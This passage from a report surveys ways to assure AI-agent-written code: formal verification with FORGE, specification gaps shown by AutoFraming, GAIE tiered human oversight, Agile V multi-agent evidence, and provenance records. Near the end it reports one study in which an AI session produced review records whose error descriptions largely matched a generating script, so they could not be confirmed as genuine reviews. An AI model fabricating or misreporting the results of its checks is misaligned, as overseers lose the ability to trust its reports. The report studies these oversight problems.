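
A test shows what a program does for one input, whereas a formal proof can cover every permitted input. Someone writes the requirement as a mathematical statement, and a program called a verifier checks whether the code satisfies it. Few engineers are trained to write such statements, and most industrial software is written in languages not designed for proof.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) try to get around both problems with FORGE, which lets engineers and agents keep working in Java:

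1. People write the requirements, and an agent (Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8) writes Java code in a restricted style, recording which requirement each part implements.
2. Ordinary programs extract a model of the code from it, consisting of the machine's operating modes and the conditions for moving between them.
3. Three verifiers check the model. Dafny checks that each transition keeps to its stated conditions. FDR4 checks that the machine can't get stuck or loop forever without responding. Isabelle checks that every mode has a way to continue and that certain facts always hold.
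4. FORGE turns each failure into an instruction to the agent, which corrects the code, and the process repeats until all three verifiers pass.

A further check looks for empty proofs, in which a verifier passes only because it had nothing to prove.

Wei and colleagues tested FORGE on controllers of 221 to 618 lines of code for a ground robot, an underwater vehicle and a robot that searches for gas leaks. In all 15 runs, the agent produced code that passed every check within two or three rounds. None of its 30 single attempts without feedback passed every check.

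The zero out of 30 is less alarming than it sounds. Eleven attempts, including all ten for the gas-leak robot, failed because the Java did not compile. A normal agent would soon have noticed and corrected that. All ten attempts for the ground robot contained a name that clashed with a reserved word. Fifteen runs in which the agent could see compilation and other preliminary errors, but not the verifiers' results, give a better comparison. Every one ended with code that failed at least one verifier.

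Not all of these failures are dangerous defects. For the gas-leak robot, the Isabelle check failed because a final mode had no way to continue, but the researchers describe the Java code's behaviour there as harmless.

The pipeline took about two to 15 minutes per run, excluding the agent's own work. Writing the requirements took considerable effort, and the agent had to avoid several common Java features. The proofs apply to the extracted model, not directly to the Java code. If the extraction is wrong, the model may pass verification but behave differently from the program. Wei and colleagues have not proved that the extraction preserves the code's meaning. They describe their results as a step towards certification, which would also require tool qualification, independence and a check of the requirements themselves.

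#### A complete proof of an incomplete specification

A proof is only as good as its specification. *AutoFraming* (Zhou, Luo and Xu, 2026) gives an example in C, the language of much embedded software. A function adds two stored numbers by copying the first to a location the caller chooses and then adding the second to the value there.

Suppose the numbers are 3 and 5, and the caller asks to store the sum where the 5 is. The function copies the 3 over the 5, then adds 3 and 3, so the result is 6 instead of 8. An existing tool had generated a specification for this function, and a verifier reported a complete proof. This call satisfies every condition in that specification, because none requires the output location to be separate from the inputs.

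AutoFraming analyses C code to find missing conditions of this kind. It produced error-free conditions for 92.9% of 84 functions from real systems, compared with about a third for the best earlier method, judging by the reported improvement. These conditions cover only which memory a function may change and what the new values depend on. Because AutoFraming works from the code, it can't discover that the function should have multiplied the numbers. If an agent derives the whole specification from its own code, a proof can't show that the code does what was intended.

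The proof is useful only if someone writes or approves the specification independently of the code. This is difficult, as Hall and Eiers's ambiguous dialysis requirements showed. But a specification is usually much shorter than the code, and a dialysis expert who can't program can help check it if someone explains the formulas in plain words.

### Tiered oversight: GAIE

Because people can't read everything, *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) proposes matching their involvement to the risk. Its framework, GAIE, sorts each task into one of three tiers based on whether it affects a function for which a regulator requires human oversight, how directly it affects customers, whether the firm can undo it without harming them, and whether it involves personal data.

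| Tier | Typical task at a bank | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing the threshold for approving loans | Approves the approach before the agent writes code, and later approves the release |
| 2 | Adding a date filter to the mobile app | Approves the release after the agent has written and tested the code |
| 3 | Changing a tool that only the bank's developers use | Steps in only if monitoring finds a problem |

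All three tiers require a record of the classification, what the agent did, the test results and a security scan. Tiers 1 and 2 also require the reviewer's identity and a signed approval.

GAIE is supposed to choose the strictest tier when the classification is uncertain, and never to reduce oversight when the risk rises. The published rules don't quite do either, because they assign every customer-facing task that isn't itself part of a regulated function to tier 2 before accounting for uncertainty or links to other systems. An internal program that feeds directly into loan approval therefore goes to tier 1, but a customer-facing program with the same link goes to tier 2, which is less strict. A bank could correct this by checking uncertainty and links first.

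Kang maps GAIE mainly to the Bank of Thailand's 2025 policy on AI risk. The policy requires human participation or oversight when AI is used for strategic functions, including approving loans, new accounts and transfers. Kang extends this requirement to code that carries out those functions. That is a sensible precaution, but the policy as Kang describes it is about AI used in the functions themselves. By Kang's count, GAIE addresses all 17 applicable requirements, but neither the Bank of Thailand's examiners nor any regulated firm's compliance staff have confirmed the mapping. An EU bank would also have trouble with tier 3, because DORA requires an independent function to approve every change.

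Kang estimates that GAIE would preserve 84% to 97% of the speed of unsupervised agents. This figure comes from a model, not from measurements. The central estimate assumes that 70% of tasks fall in tier 3 and keep 98% of their speed, 20% fall in tier 2 and keep 85%, and 10% fall in tier 1 and keep 55%:

$$0.70 \times 98\% + 0.20 \times 85\% + 0.10 \times 55\% \approx 91\%.$$

For a team that works mainly on loan approvals, the shares might be 20%, 20% and 60%, and the same formula would give about 70%. Nobody has tested whether GAIE classifies tasks correctly or whether fewer defects escape when teams use it. GAIE directs people's attention to the riskier changes, but a person who approves a loan threshold without understanding the code will miss the same defects in tier 1 as anywhere else.

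### Automatic evidence: Agile V

*Agile V* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) divides the work among several agents, which produce the evidence as they go. One agent turns an engineer's description into requirements, which a person approves. A second agent then writes the code while a third writes tests from the requirements alone. A fourth runs the tests and looks for problems, and a fifth compiles the records. A person then approves the release.

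Having separate agents write the code and the tests guards against tests that merely confirm what the code does. A wrong requirement would still reach both agents, so catching it depends heavily on the first human approval.

Koch and Wellbrock tried the method on one project of their own, a system of about 500 lines for testing electronic devices. It had eight requirements and, by the end, 54 automated tests. The code passed every test in the first round. In the second round, which followed a request for changes and used more tests, the checking agent reported ten problems, six of them major, so the first result was evidently a poor guide to what a broader set of tests might find. The agents fixed all the major problems, and the final version passed all 54 tests.

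In the Agile V study, agents produced a requirements specification, a traceability matrix, test logs and other audit documents, and each round needed only six prompts from a person. But the study had no mutation testing and no outside auditor. The claimed cost reduction of 10 to 50 times is based on an estimate of what a conventional team would have spent. The study shows that agents can write the documents for a small project, but not that the documents are true and sufficient, which is much harder to show.

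### What a provenance record should hold

When a defect appears months later, the firm needs to find out how it got into the code. A *provenance record* describes how a piece of code came about. For the payment-limit change that ignored currencies, the record could contain the following.

| Item | What the bank could find out |
|---|---|
| Model and harness version | Which other changes came from the same version |
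| Prompt and standing instructions | Whether anyone mentioned currencies |
| Context, meaning the files and data the agent read | Whether the agent had seen the rule on conversion |
| Tool output, such as test logs | Which currencies the tests covered |
| Approver, time and exact version approved | Whether the approved code was the code released |

*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) proposes a longer list that also covers the versions of the agent's tools and the isolated environment it ran in. Under the proposal, each entry states whether someone has verified it or only declared it, and each approval is tied to a *digest*, a short code calculated from the contents of the files. If anyone changes a line after the approval, the digest no longer matches and the approval doesn't apply.

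Evidence can also become outdated when the code hasn't changed. If a pump maker changes its compiler, it has to retest the compiled program but not re-approve the requirements. Koch also proposes recording a grade for how independent each check is, from an agent checking its own work to a check by a separate organisation. Using a different model for the check isn't enough to earn either of the top two grades.

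With such a record, the bank can reconstruct what happened but usually can't reproduce it exactly. The agent's output varies between runs, the supplier may have changed or withdrawn the model, and the contents of a website or database the agent consulted may have changed. The bank should therefore keep the code and the tool output, not just the instructions for generating them again.

Song's study had incomplete records of its AI reviews. For the reviews by outside models, Song recorded which model the software had requested, but not which version answered. For the reviews by the original model, an AI session had copied the results into files, and the raw output was missing. In one set of reviews, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had created the files. Song could not confirm that they were genuine reviews and excluded the whole set. A firm can reduce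 the risk of unreliable records by having the harness save the output directly, instead of relying on the agent to record it.

A record can be complete even when the check it describes is a bad one, as happened with the healthcare platform's backup monitors. Koch's proposal has passed tests of its own rules but has no results from production, and Koch does not claim that it complies with regulations.

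### Comparing the approaches

| Approach | Catches best | Tends to miss | Main cost | Acceptance for generated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent checking | Slips and gaps that the author overlooked | Misunderstandings that author and checker share | Reviewers' time, or further model runs and false alarms | Standards already require independence for some checks, but no regulator is known to have accepted a second model as independent |
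| Mutation testing | Weak or missing tests of existing code | Code and tests that are wrong in the same way | Computing time and sorting out equivalent mutants | None reported |
| Formal proof | Any departure from the written specification | A wrong or incomplete specification, or a faulty extraction | Writing the specification and restricting the code | DO-178C recognises formal methods, but no assessor is reported to have accepted FORGE's results |
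| Tiered oversight and automatic records | Missing approvals and tests, or release of the wrong version | Defects that the approver doesn't notice | Approvers' time and setting up the system | None reported; the authors did the mappings to rules themselves |

The resources the four approaches need are hard to compare because no study has used all four on the same software. FORGE's minutes of computing, Kang's assumed speeds and Koch and Wellbrock's estimated savings measure different things, and FORGE's figure leaves out the work of writing the requirements.

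In the example of 30 escaped defects, five are ordinary ones that the reviewer happened to miss. Better tests, a fresh reviewing session or a proof could catch many of these. The other 25 come from the wrong meaning of "business day", and the bank will catch them only if the right meaning comes from somewhere else, such as an expert who approves the specification, a test based on a real contract, or a comparison with the old system's results. GAIE and Agile V at least include a step where a person could supply the right meaning before the agent writes any code.

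A firm can add any of these methods to its existing checks without asking permission, despite the lack of reported acceptance. But if it wants to drop an existing check because a new one has passed, it has to persuade an assessor, and the evidence so far comes mostly from small programs and from the people who designed the method.
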